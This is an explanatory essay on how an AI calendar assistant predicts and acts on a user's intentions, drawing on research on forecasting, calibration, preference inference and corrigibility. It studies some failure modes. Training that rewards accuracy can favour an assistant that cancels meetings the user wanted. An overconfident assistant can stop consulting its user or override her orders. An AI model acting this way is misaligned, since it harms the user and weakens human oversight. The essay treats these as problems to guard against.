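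People often fail to do what they sincerely intend to do. In *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006), Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled 47 experiments that randomly assigned people either to a treatment that strengthened their intention to do something or to a comparison group, then recorded what both groups did. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations but changed behaviour by only 0.36. The typical treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the comparison group, but exceeded only about 64% of that group in the behaviour itself.

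Random assignment makes this better evidence than a survey. In a survey, people who already exercise will both intend to exercise and do it, which makes intentions seem more influential than they are. The experiments show that changing people's intentions does change their behaviour, but by much less. Webb and Sheeran found that intentions had less influence when people had little control over the behaviour, and when circumstances encouraged habits. Both conditions could apply to the woman. Her 2 pm call overruns because other people keep talking, and she may skip a weekly meeting without deciding to.

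In a later review, *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (2016), Sheeran and Webb estimated that people carry out roughly half of their intentions. That is close to Augur's 52%, but probably by coincidence. Much of the research on intentions concerns health, and missing a meeting usually disappoints other people in a way that skipping a run doesn't.

### Forecasts from everything on the screen

Coordinate and Augur forecast a few events that their designers had chosen. Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, instead had a language model read emails or screenshots and write short statements about the user, each with a confidence score. The model could infer from a wedding invitation on the screen, for example, that the user had been invited (full confidence) and that he needed to buy or rent a suit (confidence 0.4). When new evidence arrived, the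 system retrieved related statements and revised their wording and confidence. It also rated how quickly each statement would go out of date.

Eighteen people ran the system on their last 200 emails and judged a sample of its statements, rating 76% as correct. Some mistakes came from treating everything in the inbox as evidence about its owner. One participant found that the system had made a fairly confident statement about their interests based on a phishing email.

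Most of these statements describe a person rather than predict anything. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) tried to predict what people would do next on their phones. They took four weeks of screenshots from 20 people, who had agreed to recording that clearly intruded on their privacy, and used a vision model to label about 360,000 actions. Their predictor, LongNAP, reads a user's last 16 actions and writes a guess about what the user is doing. It uses that guess to search its notes on the user's earlier behaviour, revises the guess using what it finds, and predicts the next eight actions. Nobody has to label the right answers for training, because another language model compares the prediction with what the user did next and scores the similarity from 0 to 1.

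When the researchers trained a separate LongNAP for each user, its predictions for the final week scored 0.38 on average, against 0.27 for the best alternative. Only 17.1% of its predictions reached 0.5, the score at which the predicted and actual sequences broadly match. The researchers measured confidence by drawing twenty predictions and checking how closely they agreed. In the tenth of cases where the predictions agreed most, 25.9% reached 0.5. Some users were much easier to predict than others, with average scores ranging from 0.30 to 0.46.

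These numbers are lower than Coordinate's 92%, but Coordinate chose between two answers, while LongNAP had to pick out a sequence from thousands of possibilities. LongNAP also looked only about two minutes ahead, since each of the eight labelled actions covers about 15 seconds of phone use. It uses a small model, and a larger one may do better. For the Thursday review, though, watching the woman's whole screen may add little to a record of which meetings she attended, and a yes-or-no forecast is much easier to check afterwards.

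### When an old intention becomes due

Suppose the woman wrote that she would drop out of the project reviews once her budget was signed off. A week later, she gets an email about a revised draft of the budget. A memory system that searches for related text will find her remark, because both messages mention the budget. But nobody has signed off on the budget yet, so it would be wrong for the assistant to start declining reviews.

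*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates evidence that a person intended something from evidence that the time has come to act on it. Its system, Pro-Memory, keeps a record of each unfinished intention, with the goal, any condition attached to it, whether it applies once or repeatedly, and links to the messages that support it. When something new happens, the system checks the intention against only the earlier messages, so the budget email can't serve as proof both of what she wanted and that the moment has arrived. The system then acts, looks for a missing fact or waits. It drops one-off intentions after acting on them, and any intention the user has withdrawn.

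Bei and colleagues tested Pro-Memory on a simulated week with 80 decision points. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, it carried out 70% of the user's intentions on time, compared with 43% for the same model without a memory system and 64% for the best rival memory system. It raised eight false alarms, compared with 18 without a memory system and seven for that rival. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, false alarms more than doubled when the researchers replaced the linked messages with recent ones. In one case, the user cancelled a planned call to an insurance desk, and Pro-Memory dropped the intention, but a rival system later proposed the call.

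The gain over the best rival on the stronger model is modest for a test of this size, and Pro-Memory still missed a quarter of the intentions altogether. Real life is also harder because a person may give up an intention without telling anyone, whereas the designers of a simulation know what its user intends at every point. Even so, the distinction is useful for forecasting. The woman's September remark makes it much more likely that she will skip reviews after the budget is signed off, but it is little evidence about the reviews before then.

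### Checking the forecasts against what happened

To decide whether to believe a particular assistant's 90%, a designer needs that assistant's own forecasts and a record of what happened, which these results don't provide. Suppose the assistant spends its first two months forecasting which meetings the woman will miss, without acting on the forecasts. The figures in this example are invented.

| Forecast that she will miss it | Meetings | Absences expected | Actual absences | Sum of squared errors |
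|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 6 | 3.30 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 5 | 2.50 |
| 10% | 20 | 2 | 2 | 1.80 |
| All | 40 | 16 | 13 | 7.60 |

The 10% and 50% forecasts are well calibrated. The assistant is most likely to act on the 90% forecasts, but these are too high, because she missed only 60% of those meetings.

The last column leads to the *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, which sums up a set of forecasts in one number:

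Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

Here *n* is the number of forecasts, *pᵢ* is the forecast for meeting *i*, and *yᵢ* is 1 if she missed it and 0 if she attended. In the first row, each of the six absences adds (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and each of the four attendances adds (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81, for a row total of 3.30. The total for all rows is 7.60, which divided by 40 meetings gives a score of 0.19. Lower scores are better. Perfect forecasts score 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the assistant had said 60% instead of 90% for the first ten meetings, its score would have been about 0.17.

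A Brier score means little without a comparison. The woman missed 13 of the 40 meetings, or 32.5%. An assistant that gave every meeting a 32.5% chance of being missed would have been perfectly calibrated over the two months, but its forecasts would not have shown which meetings she was more likely to miss. It would have scored 0.22, so the real forecasts were somewhat better.

Shaikh and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.17 for the general user model's statements, and 0.36 for a version that couldn't retrieve earlier statements. The two versions were about equally accurate, at 76% and 73%, so nearly all of the difference came from how well their confidence matched their accuracy. But giving every statement from the full system a confidence of 0.76 would have scored about 0.18. The system's own confidence scores were therefore only slightly better overall than a constant one, although participants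 judged every statement with the highest score to be correct. Most of the error came from too little confidence, which the researchers prefer to too much. An underconfident assistant would ask some unnecessary questions, while an overconfident one would act when it shouldn't.

Small samples limit what such a table can show. If the 90% forecasts were sound, the woman would miss six or fewer of ten meetings only about 1% of the time, so the first row is good evidence of a problem. Eight absences out of ten would have been unremarkable. A designer would need about 70 such meetings to have a good chance of noticing that a 90% forecast should be 80%. Pooling several users' records would provide that many sooner, but it could hide differences in how well the forecasts work for each person.

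The Brier score also penalises errors in both directions equally, though one may do more harm than the other. In *Continuous Time Bayesian Networks for Inferring Users’ Presence and Activities*, Nodelman and Horvitz (2003) scored Coordinate's forecasts of when people would return to their computers or switch programs. The penalty grew with the size of the error, and the rate could differ for predicting too early and too late. Suppose the assistant is forecasting when the woman's 2 pm call will end. Each minute too early adds 3 points, because the organiser waits for her, and each minute too late adds 1. If the call ends at 3:10, a forecast of 2:55 gets 45 points and a forecast of 3:25 gets 15. Nodelman and Horvitz found that adding training data often made their models worse by this measure, apparently because they had not trained the models to reduce these penalties.

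### Forecasts that make themselves true

The table is informative only because the assistant left those forty meetings alone. Suppose the woman now tells it to turn down the meetings she isn't going to make, and it declines every meeting it thinks she has more than an 85% chance of missing. Ten meetings qualify, each with a forecast of 90%. She would have missed six of them and attended four, but because the assistant declines them all, she attends none. Its log now contains ten forecasts of 90% followed by ten absences, and the Brier score for this group falls from 0.33 to 0.01. The assistant was badly overconfident, but the log makes it look slightly too cautious, so when it learns from the log, it raises the forecast to 100%.

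Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues call predictions like these *performative* because people or programs act on them and so change the outcomes being predicted. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), they call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. Retraining such a model on new data from its use leaves it unchanged, so the data give no sign that anything is wrong.

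The assistant's forecast that she will miss a meeting in this group can settle at either 60% or 100%. If it starts at 60%, the assistant declines nothing, she misses 60% of the meetings, and the forecast stays the same. If it starts at 90%, the assistant declines every meeting, so she misses them all and the forecast rises to 100%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a single stable point if outcomes shift gently enough as the model changes and the scoring of errors meets some technical conditions. The 85% cut-off violates the first condition, because a tiny rise in the forecast can make the assistant decline every meeting she would have attended.

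The harmful stable forecast also has a better (lower) Brier score than the other one. A forecast of 60%, which leaves the meetings in place, scores 0.24, while a forecast of 100%, which leads the assistant to cancel them all, scores 0. Training that rewarded the assistant only for accuracy after deployment would therefore favour the version that cancels meetings she wanted to attend.

Helpful actions can distort the log in the opposite direction. Suppose the woman misses 90% of certain meetings without a reminder but only 20% with one. The assistant reminds her whenever it thinks she will probably be absent, so the log mostly shows her attending. If the assistant learns from the log without accounting for the reminders, it concludes that she reliably attends and stops sending them. She starts missing meetings again, the predicted chance of absence rises, the reminders resume, and the cycle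 repeats.

As a partial solution, the assistant can record what it did about each meeting and forecast what will happen if it does nothing. It can then compare the meetings where it sent a reminder with those where it didn't. But if it declines a meeting, no later analysis can show whether the person would have gone.

### Asking in a random share of cases

The assistant can keep some of that evidence by asking her about a random tenth of the low-stakes meetings that pass the 85% mark and declining the rest as instructed. If she says she means to go, it leaves the acceptance in place and records whether she turns up. Important meetings don't need random sampling, because the assistant should be asking about them anyway.

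Suppose 200 low-stakes meetings a year pass the mark. The assistant asks about 20 of them, and she tells it to decline 12. That suggests a true rate of 60%. With only 20 answers, the margin is wide, from roughly 39% to 78%, but an estimate of 90% is still too high. Without the questions, the assistant could keep declining about 80 meetings a year that she would have attended.

The assistant would interrupt the person 20 times, 12 of them needlessly. Asking less often would reduce the interruptions but might miss the problem. If the assistant asked about only 2% of these meetings, it would ask four times a year, and there would be a 13% chance that all four answers agreed with its forecast. It could also ask about every such meeting for the first few weeks and then ask about a smaller share. By the tenth question, it would probably have seen a warning sign, before it had wrongly declined many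 meetings.

To check its forecasts, the assistant has to choose at random which cases to ask about. *Bayesphone*, by Horvitz, Koch and colleagues, describes a phone program that used the same kind of attendance model as Coordinate to decide which calls should ring during a meeting. Before some meetings, it asked whether the user would attend, and if no answer came within three minutes, it acted on its forecast. It asked only when the answer was likely to improve its handling of calls enough to justify the interruption. That rule is sensible for handling calls but poor for checking forecasts, because the program is unlikely to ask when it is confident but wrong. The assistant may ask more often about some kinds of meeting than others, as long as it records the chance of asking in each case and weights the answers accordingly. If it had a one-in-twenty chance of asking about a meeting, the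 answer counts for twenty meetings.

Asking has its own weakness, because people's answers predict their behaviour imperfectly. If the woman says she will go, the assistant can check whether she does, but if she tells it to decline, it learns only what she wants and never finds out whether she would have gone. The question may also change her behaviour, if only by reminding her of the meeting. In *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote* (1987), Anthony Greenwald and colleagues found that students were more likely to vote after someone asked whether they expected to, though a larger replication in 2003 found no effect.

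A designer could measure what she does without interference by having the assistant do nothing in a random share of cases and seeing whether she attends. This interrupts nobody, but it leaves an organiser waiting each time the forecast was right, and it means ignoring her instruction to decline unless she has agreed to the experiment. For most assistants, asking her is better, because what she wants done about a meeting matters more than whether she would have ended up attending. The assistant should ask less often as evidence builds up, but it shouldn't stop completely, since a new job or a new manager can make an accurate forecast wrong within a week.

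## Weighing behaviour against the person's own account

An assistant can learn what the person it works for wants by watching her and by asking her. Suppose she says that the project reviews matter to her and that she means to keep going, but she has missed nine of the last ten. Her record is the better guide to whether she will attend on Thursday, since people carry out only about half of what they intend. The probability that she wants to attend is harder to estimate, because she may be mistaken about what she wants, or she may be right about it and bad at getting to meetings.

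### Past choices against written instructions

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared predictions based on people's past choices with predictions based on their written instructions. They had 267 American adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, such as a certain sum against a chance of a larger one. The participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. An agent's choice could determine their bonus, so they had a reason to write good instructions. For each person, Ellis and Huang showed the 13 choices to one agent and the instructions to another, both running Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. The participants then did the same with 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would compare their answers with the agents' predictions.

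The agent given a person's past choices predicted 74% of their new ones, and the agent given their instructions predicted 71%, a difference of less than half a question over 13 questions. An agent given no information about the person predicted 65%, partly because some pairs had an obviously better option. An agent given only two past choices did as well as the one given instructions, as long as those choices came from the harder pairs.

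The instructions were short, averaging 239 characters. When Claude wrote a much longer description of each person from the same 13 choices, an agent using that description predicted 73%, about as well as the agent that saw the choices. A written description can therefore convey these preferences, but most people didn't manage to write one that did. Descriptions by GPT-5.4 did no better than people's own.

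Choices had the largest advantage over instructions among people whose preferences followed no simple rule. For example, someone might prefer a certain prize to an 80% chance of a bigger one, yet prefer a 20% chance of the bigger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. Under standard theory, their preference should stay the same, because both probabilities have shrunk by the same factor. Ellis and Huang counted up to four such reversals per person. Each reversal was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 points for instructions and 2.6 points for choices. For people with no reversals, the two were about equally accurate.

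Past choices did better for 46% of participants, instructions did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Some of that variation must be luck, since a single question could move a person from one group to another. Leaving out ties, 56% of participants picked the agent that suited them better, which in a sample of this size is not reliably different from chance. Asking the woman whether her assistant should go by her words or her habits would therefore be a poor way to decide.

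Ellis and Huang also gave an agent both sources and examined the cases where the two conflicted, about a quarter of the total. Claude followed the written instructions in 67% of its conflicts, and GPT-5.4 in 49%. Ellis and Huang suggest that the companies' training methods explain the difference, but they did not test this. A designer who replaces one model with another may unintentionally change how much weight the assistant gives to what a person says.

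Neither a person's choices nor their instructions should automatically take priority when the two conflict. Each question had only two answers, so whenever the predictions differed, exactly one was right. If they differed in a quarter of the cases, a three-point overall lead for the choices means that the choices gave the right prediction in about 56% of the conflicts and the instructions in about 44%.

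### The reasons people give

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, asked 50 people who handle email at work to play a project manager. Each participant saw 15 pairs of incoming emails and said which email in each pair they would rather have an AI help answer. The emails varied in urgency, the effort a reply would take, the sender's importance, and whether the request was routine. Afterwards, the participants ranked these four factors by importance.

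Participants ranked urgency first, but it did not predict which emails they had picked. Effort was the best predictor. Lai and colleagues then built one simple scoring rule from the rankings and another from the picks. The first gave urgency 40% of the weight and effort 30%, while the second gave urgency no weight and effort 55%.

| Basis of the prediction | Lotteries (Ellis and Huang) | Emails (Lai and colleagues) |
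|---|---|---|
| No information about preferences | 65% | 55.2%, by always guessing the commoner answer |
| Equal weight for every factor | Not applicable | 58.9% |
| The person's own account | 71% | 57.7% |
| Past behaviour | 74% | 61.3% |
| A conventional model fitted to past behaviour | 75% | 60.5% |

The behavioural rule beat the stated one by 3.6 points, or 27 comparisons out of 750. It beat equal weights, which do not depend on anyone's preferences, by only 18 comparisons. Both gains are probably overstated, because Lai and colleagues scored the rule on the same 750 comparisons from which they took the behavioural weights. The best trained model, which they tested on comparisons not used to train it, beat equal weights by 1.6 points.

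The test also put the stated rule at a disadvantage. Urgency and effort were nearly tied in the rankings, with average positions of 2.06 and 2.18, and the survey form listed urgency first. Weights of 40% and 30% exaggerated that small difference. The weights also came from the group's average, so the test never checked any participant's own ranking against that participant's choices.

When participants explained each choice straight after making it, they mentioned urgency in about 20% of their reasons. In the survey at the end, 66% of participants mentioned it. Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent emails are easier to remember and that a deadline sounds more professional than a wish to avoid effort. If they are right, an assistant will learn more by asking someone about the email in front of her than by asking when she generally wants help.

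### Why better predictions don't cancel a commitment

Ellis and Huang test their agents against what people chose later, and Lai and colleagues test their rules against choices people had already made. Neither study measures what people would endorse on reflection. If someone makes the same mistake in both rounds of lotteries, an agent that copies the mistake is scored as correct.

Nobody else was relying on the participants' answers, either. A participant who said she disliked risk and then chose the riskier lottery let no one down, but the woman has promised to present her colleague's figures.

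The instructions and rankings also described general tastes, such as a preference for safe bets, whereas "I'll be there on Thursday" is a decision about a particular case. Bratman argued that people make other plans around their decisions, as the woman will have done around this one. People can describe their general tastes poorly and still mean what they say about a specific plan.

The experiments support using a person's behaviour when they have said little. If the woman has never mentioned when she likes to meet, her past bookings are a good basis for suggesting a time. If she has said only that she likes "a bit of space" between meetings, her calendar can show whether that means ten minutes or an hour.

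### The noisy-choice model

To get from behaviour to preferences, an assistant needs an assumption about how people choose. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe the usual one, which gives the probability that a person picks option *c*:

P(*c*) = exp(*β* × *r*(*c*)) / Σ exp(*β* × *r*(*c′*))

Here *r*(*c*) is how much the option is worth to her, and the sum covers every option she had. The number *β* (beta) sets how reliably she picks the better option. When *β* is zero, she chooses at random, and as it rises she makes fewer mistakes. If one of two options is worth a point more than the other, she picks it 73% of the time when *β* is 1 and 95% of the time when *β* is 3.

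The assistant then reasons backwards with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, and gives more weight to preferences that would have made her choice likely. Suppose the woman accepted a weekly review once, as a series, and has since missed nine of the ten meetings. To keep the sums simple, the assistant considers only two possibilities, that going is worth one point more to her than skipping or one point less, and starts with even odds. Each absence multiplies the odds that she prefers skipping by exp(*β*), and each attendance divides them by the same factor, so the ten weeks multiply them by exp(8*β*). If *β* is 1, the odds that she prefers skipping are nearly 3,000 to 1. If *β* is 0.1, they are about 2.2 to 1, a probability of 69%.

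So the assistant's conclusion depends heavily on *β*. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that setting it too high is especially harmful, because the learner then takes mistakes for preferences. Estimating *β* from the person's behaviour helps, and the study found that a well-chosen value can roughly account for many systematic biases.

But lowering *β* doesn't solve the problem of the weekly review. With two options, the formula always gives the preferred one at least a 50% chance, so it can describe someone who is careless but not someone who wants to attend and usually fails to. If she misses nine reviews in ten, the formula can explain this only as a wish to skip or a very unlikely run of random errors. Lowering *β* makes the assistant less sure that she wants to skip, but never leads it to conclude from her absences that she wants to go.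 The model is still standard despite this limitation. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which concerns training language models on people's comparisons of the models' answers, notes that the usual formula treats errors as random noise rather than as bias. It proposes changing *β* so that less trustworthy comparisons count for less.

The assistant also has to know which options the person had. Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner that is wrong about the options may misjudge the person's preferences. At three o'clock on Thursday, the woman may be choosing between staying on a client's call and leaving it. If she stays, the assistant learns that she doesn't want to walk out on a client, but very little about whether she values the review.

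Words fit the formula too, because people choose what to say. The woman accepted the series when she could have declined it. Suppose *β* is 2 for her replies to invitations, because she considers them carefully, and 0.1 for her attendance, because other people's calls often keep her away. Her single acceptance lowers the odds that she would rather skip by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4, which brings the probability down from 69% to 23%. Someone who thought she clicked "accept" without reading would choose different values and reach the opposite conclusion. The formula combines words and actions consistently, but it doesn't determine how much to trust either.

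People may also still be finding out what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models a person who gets better over time at estimating what things are worth to her. In her first month on a team, the woman might accept every review because she can't yet tell which are useful. An assistant should give those early acceptances less weight than the ones she makes a year later.

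### What behaviour alone cannot reveal

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that no amount of observation can pick out the right formula for inferring a person's preferences from her behaviour, even if the formula allows for lateness, forgetfulness and overrunning calls. The paper models a person as a reward function, which gives the value she places on each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour, with whatever errors and biases she has. The assistant sees only the behaviour, not the reward function or planner that produced it.

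Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because one can always choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person values. The woman's absences could then have at least three explanations. She may want what she does and be perfectly good at getting it, want the opposite and be perfectly bad at getting it, or want nothing and act purely from habit. The last two are absurd, but all three predict the same behaviour next Thursday, so watching her for another year wouldn't show which is right.

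When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies it, and argue that the absurd explanations are among the shortest. A realistic account of the woman would have to say how badly she judges time, when she puts things off, and how much each habit affects her. Reversing both her values and her planner adds almost nothing to the program's length, so we can't use simplicity to tell a wish from its opposite. These arguments assume a reasonable programming language, and the claim that the realistic account is longer is a conjecture.

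People can work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must therefore share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. For example, if someone runs into a meeting ten minutes late and apologises, everyone assumes that she wanted to be on time. An assistant needs similar assumptions, such as that a person held up by an overrunning call has not chosen to skip the next meeting. Its designer has to put these assumptions in and should be able to say what they are.

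Speech is behaviour, so the theorem also applies to what the woman says. Her statement that the reviews matter to her is evidence only if the assistant assumes that people mostly mean what they say about their own wishes. This assumption is modest, and most users would want their assistant to make it, but it can fail in particular cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's judgements of their own values changed with the order of the questions.

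The result also means that the match rates in the lottery experiment don't establish why a person behaved as they did, since a prediction can be accurate whichever explanation is true.

### When someone wants two things

Some people's behaviour conflicts with their wishes because they want different things at different moments. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) describe a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, but she may be hoping he will take it away. If she had finished a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably be right.

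Kleinberg and colleagues build a model of this for online platforms. Each user has an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self, which considers whether staying is worthwhile. The reflective self gets an average value *v* from each item for as long as its interest lasts, and gives up *W*, the value of doing something else. After each item, its interest continues with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, the user still can't leave until an item fails to tempt the impulsive self, which each item tempts with probability *p*. If the user visits at all, the expected length of a session and its expected value to the reflective self are:

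Length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each formula covers the time when the user is glad to be there, and the second covers the time when she can't stop. Take *W* = 1, *v* = 2 and *q* = 0.5. With no temptation (*p* = 0), a session lasts two items on average and is worth 2 to her. If *p* rises to 0.5, it lasts three items and is worth 1. If *p* is two-thirds, it lasts four items and is worth nothing. Beyond that, she is better off staying away, so if a platform kept increasing the temptation, her sessions would get longer until she suddenly quit.

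A session can also double in length for a good reason. If *p* stays at zero and *q* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, sessions again last four items, but they are now worth 4. A platform that recorded only length would count both cases as the same improvement. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform is trying to make its users happy, so its mistake comes from treating behaviour as preference, not from greed.

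An assistant can make the same mistake, getting better at predicting a person while serving her worse. If she opens her inbox every time the assistant shows her a new message, it may learn to show her more messages. If she always postpones her tax return when the assistant offers to reschedule it, the assistant may learn to offer sooner.

Kleinberg and colleagues choose to treat the reflective self's preferences as the real ones. That is reasonable for potato chips, but a person's words don't always come from her reflective self. She may accept an invitation to a review on impulse, to clear a notification or please the organiser, and then decide deliberately on Thursday that her time is better spent elsewhere. The assistant can't tell from the acceptance and the absence alone which was the considered choice. It would help to ask her a few questions about meetings she has missed, particularly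 whether she was sorry to have missed them.

### Why deferring to a well-informed person is never worse

An assistant that is unsure whether to trust a person's behaviour or their own account can propose an action and let the person decide. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues work out when this is worthwhile. Their example is a robot whose owner can switch it off, but the same mathematics applies to an assistant considering whether to decline a meeting.

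Let *U* be the value to the woman of declining the meeting rather than leaving it alone. She knows *U*, but the assistant has only a probability for each possible value. If the assistant declines at once, the expected value is E[*U*]. If it does nothing, the value is zero. If it proposes declining and waits, she agrees when *U* is positive and refuses when *U* is negative. She therefore gets the larger of *U* and zero, so the expected value is E[max(*U*, 0)].

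Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as *U* and at least as large as zero. Its average must then be at least as large as the value of either alternative:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

So waiting for her decision is never worse than acting or doing nothing, and it is strictly better whenever the assistant thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. Her answer gives the assistant information with no downside, since it can correct a bad decision without spoiling a good one.

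The figures invented earlier show the size of the benefit. Acting saves five minutes if she wants to decline and loses an hour if she doesn't. The values below are in minutes, and doing nothing is always worth zero.

| Goal probability | Decline at once | Propose and wait | Gain over the better alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | −50.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 90% | −1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 95% | 1.75 | 4.75 | 3 |
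| 99% | 4.35 | 4.95 | 0.6 |
| 100% | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Her answer is most useful when the assistant is nearly undecided between declining the meeting and leaving it alone. It adds little when the chance that she would agree to decline is 15%, because the assistant would have left the meeting alone anyway, or when the chance is 99%, because she would almost certainly have agreed.

The proof requires her to answer correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. Adults make mistakes too, so suppose the woman gives the wrong answer with the same probability whatever she really wants. If the assistant is 95% sure of her goal, waiting is still better than declining at once unless she is wrong more than 39% of the time. At 99%, the limit falls to 11%. At 100%, any chance of error makes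 waiting worse, since the assistant believes it has nothing to learn from her. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for a machine with no uncertainty and a human who sometimes errs.

An overconfident assistant may therefore stop consulting its principal for a bad reason. If it puts the goal probability at 99% and expects the woman to answer wrongly 15% of the time, it will decline without asking. If the true goal probability is 60%, she loses 21 minutes on average. She would have lost about one minute if the assistant had waited for her answer, even with her mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent that is too sure of its own evaluations will be hard to correct, but they also warn that too much uncertainty would make it useless.

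The proof also assumes that the machine loses nothing by asking and that the decision happens only once. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows that small changes to these assumptions, or to the assumption that the human is rational, can produce a machine that no longer defers.

Another difficulty is that the assistant may know something its principal doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) imagine a user who wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Matching code scores 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. Old code on the new system fails harmlessly and scores −1, but new code on the old system crashes the computer and scores −5.

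If the assistant always asks but can't say which code it has, the user does best to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. The pair do better if the assistant runs old code immediately and asks only about new code, which is worth 1.75. Under the best policy, then, the assistant sometimes acts without asking a perfectly rational user, because she can't take account of what it knows when she answers.

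Garber and colleagues also prove that an assistant loses nothing by leaving the decision to the user if it can tell her everything it has observed. A calendar assistant can usually do almost that. When it asks "Decline Thursday's review?", it can add that the 2 pm call has overrun in eight of the last ten weeks. The woman knows how much she cares about the review and whether she could leave the call early, so once she also has the assistant's information, she is in a better position to decide than it is.

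### When inference beats obedience

Deferring to someone's answer doesn't mean following every order literally. If a person tells an assistant to invite colleagues to a meeting at 3 am, they almost certainly mean 3 pm. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines how much a machine can gain by acting on a person's inferred preferences instead of their orders.

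In a model by Milli and colleagues, a human knows what she values but sometimes gives the wrong order at random, as the noisy-choice formula describes. An obedient robot carries out each order. A second robot estimates her preferences from all her orders so far, then does what that estimate implies is best. Milli and colleagues prove that, if the second robot's model of her is right, the ideal version of it never does worse on average than the obedient one. This ideal robot obeys every order only if she never makes a mistake. The more mistakes she makes, the more it can eventually gain by correcting them, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

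The ideal robot chooses the action with the highest expected value given everything it has seen. Obeying the latest order is always one of its options, so it departs from the order only when another action has a higher expected value. But it calculates that value from its own model of the person, so if the model is wrong, disobeying may turn out worse than obeying.

Milli and colleagues simulated a robot taking orders from a person whose preferences depended on ten features of each action. When the robot's model left out some of these features, the robot disobeyed more often than it should have and could end up doing worse than if it had obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to the model did much less harm. The robot was then more obedient than it needed to be at first, but it still learned to improve on the orders.

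Suppose a calendar assistant judges meetings only by their length, their subject and the number of people invited. A woman accepts a long review on an unrelated subject because she hopes to join the organiser's team. The assistant's model has no feature for that reason, so the assistant treats her acceptance as a mistake. It becomes more confident of this as it sees more of her calendar, because the extra data makes its estimates for the existing features more precise without adding the missing one.

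Milli and colleagues propose a way to check whether a robot's model of a person's preferences is missing something that matters to that person. The robot adopts whichever preferences would make the person's orders so far most probable. A single order is nearly always the best choice under some set of preferences, so the robot should nearly always agree with a first order. If it often disagrees, its model is probably incomplete. In the simulation, the robot obeyed for ten rounds while recording what it would have done in response to each order taken alone. If it would have disobeyed too often, it went on obeying after those rounds. When the model was missing features, this robot did better than one without the check, and when the model was complete, it did just as well.

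A designer could adapt the idea by having an assistant follow the woman's instructions for its first few weeks and note each one that its model can't explain. If it finds many, it should keep doing as she says. Milli and colleagues similarly think that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

Even with a perfect model, the proof covers only the results of each action and assumes that the person gets nothing from being obeyed. But participants in the study by Oh and colleagues lost trust in an agent that skipped an approval step, even though its work was correct. The proof also leaves out the colleague who is waiting for his figures.

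The check also misses any feature that doesn't affect the orders it sees. If the woman attends one dull review a year because it falls on the anniversary of a friend's death, ten ordinary weeks will give the assistant no sign that its model is incomplete, and it will be most confident when her word is the only evidence of what she wants.

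## Setting the thresholds for acting, asking and waiting

Once an assistant has estimated the goal probability, the usual rule is to act if that probability is above an *action threshold* and otherwise to ask or wait. Some designers have let users choose the thresholds, and others have calculated them from the value of each possible outcome.

### Cut-offs that users choose

Pattie Maes's group at MIT let users set the thresholds. Her 1994 article on agents that reduce work and information overload, summarised in Brandeis University's course notes *Agents*, describes four agents, for email, meetings, news and entertainment. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) explains how the email and meeting agents decided when to step in.

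Each agent recorded its user's actions, such as filing a message or declining an invitation, along with the situation in which each occurred. In a new situation, the agent looked up the few most similar past ones, predicted what the user would do, and computed a confidence from 0 to 1. If the confidence was above a "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggested the action. If it was above a higher "do-it" threshold, the agent acted without asking and added the action to a report the user could read later.

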